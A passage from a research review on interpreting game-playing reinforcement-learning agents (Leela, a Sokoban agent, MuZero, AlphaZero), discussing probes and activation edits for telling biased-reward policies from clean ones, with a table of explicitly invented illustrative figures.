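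In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose, so the value output was not at fault. Sandmann and colleagues then ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the policy the right answer, so they conclude that the policy had learned to play safely in more ordinary positions and did the same here.

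To test this explanation, they calculated which change in the activations would make the policy give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the dropped solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 more and lost 129 that Leela had solved. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

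An experimenter who saw only the final policy might have concluded that someone had rewarded Leela for playing safely. Checking the value output and the training target as well shows that the fault is in the policy. The main limitation is that Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one network, although they found dropped solutions in several.

### Planning without a tree search, and with a learned model

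Leela learned from games and move choices produced by a tree search, so some look-ahead in its network is perhaps unsurprising. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no tree search or built-in model of the game. It played Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. They used probes to find concepts that a planner would need, watched plans form in the activations, and confirmed that changing those plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computing time before a move. The agent's planning method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

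Taking the search away from an agent, or never giving it one, therefore does not guarantee that it can't plan for a biased reward.

MuZero has an explicit search, but it searches with a learned model of the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model is generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and that it gets worse the more a policy differs from the one that collected the training data. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that the model also becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but that MuZero still plays well because its planning corrects the errors. The policy also guides the search, which keeps it mostly in situations the model has learned about.

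In MuZero, a high predicted reward can come from a biased training reward or from an error in the model. Replaying the same moves in the real game separates the two. If the model predicts 0.9 for moves that earn 0.8 in training reward and 0.2 in true reward, the model's error is 0.1 and the reward's bias is 0.6.

### Comparing a biased and a clean agent

Michaud and colleagues compared the scores of agents trained on learned and true rewards, but they did not look inside those agents. None of the other studies in this section compares the activations of biased and clean agents either, though an experimenter could use their methods to do so. The comparison would need more than one network of each kind. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times on the same reward and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two runs gave one defence a probability of about 90 per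 cent, while the other two strongly preferred a different defence. With only one biased and one clean network, an experimenter could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the reward.

The comparison could use the chess position from the previous section, where White can give checkmate or take a queen and lose. If each point captured adds a bonus of 0.3 to the final result, taking the queen is worth 1.7 and checkmate is worth 1. A network that has learned this reward and one that wrongly predicts a win after the capture should both give the capture a high value, but only the first network's activations should indicate a loss.

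A probe for the game result could distinguish these cases. The experimenter would have to fit the probe to positions where material and result are unrelated, or it might detect material instead. Each network also needs its own probe, because separate training runs store the same feature in different activations.

The next step is to reduce the weight of material inside each network. These invented figures show how often the policy would choose the losing capture across many such positions:

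| | Clean networks | Biased networks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15% | 70% |
| Less weight on material | 13% | 30% |
| Placebo edit of the same size | 15% | 66% |

In the biased networks, the edit reduces losing captures by 40 percentage points and the placebo reduces them by only 4, so most of the effect comes from material. If the edit also lowers the value output after the capture, one feature probably drives both the policy and value outputs. If the value output stays the same, the preference is only in the policy.

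The result feature needs a similar test, since the network may contain it without using it. If the network adds the result and the bonus, changing the feature from a loss to a win should raise the value of the capture by 2, from 1.7 to 3.7.

Running the training search on the same positions, as Sandmann and colleagues did, would show whether the reward is responsible. With a bonus of 0.3, the search should give most of its visits to the capture, so a policy that takes the queen has learned what its reward favours. With a bonus of 0.1, the search should choose checkmate, so a policy that still takes the queen has learned a habit that its training reward would correct in that position.
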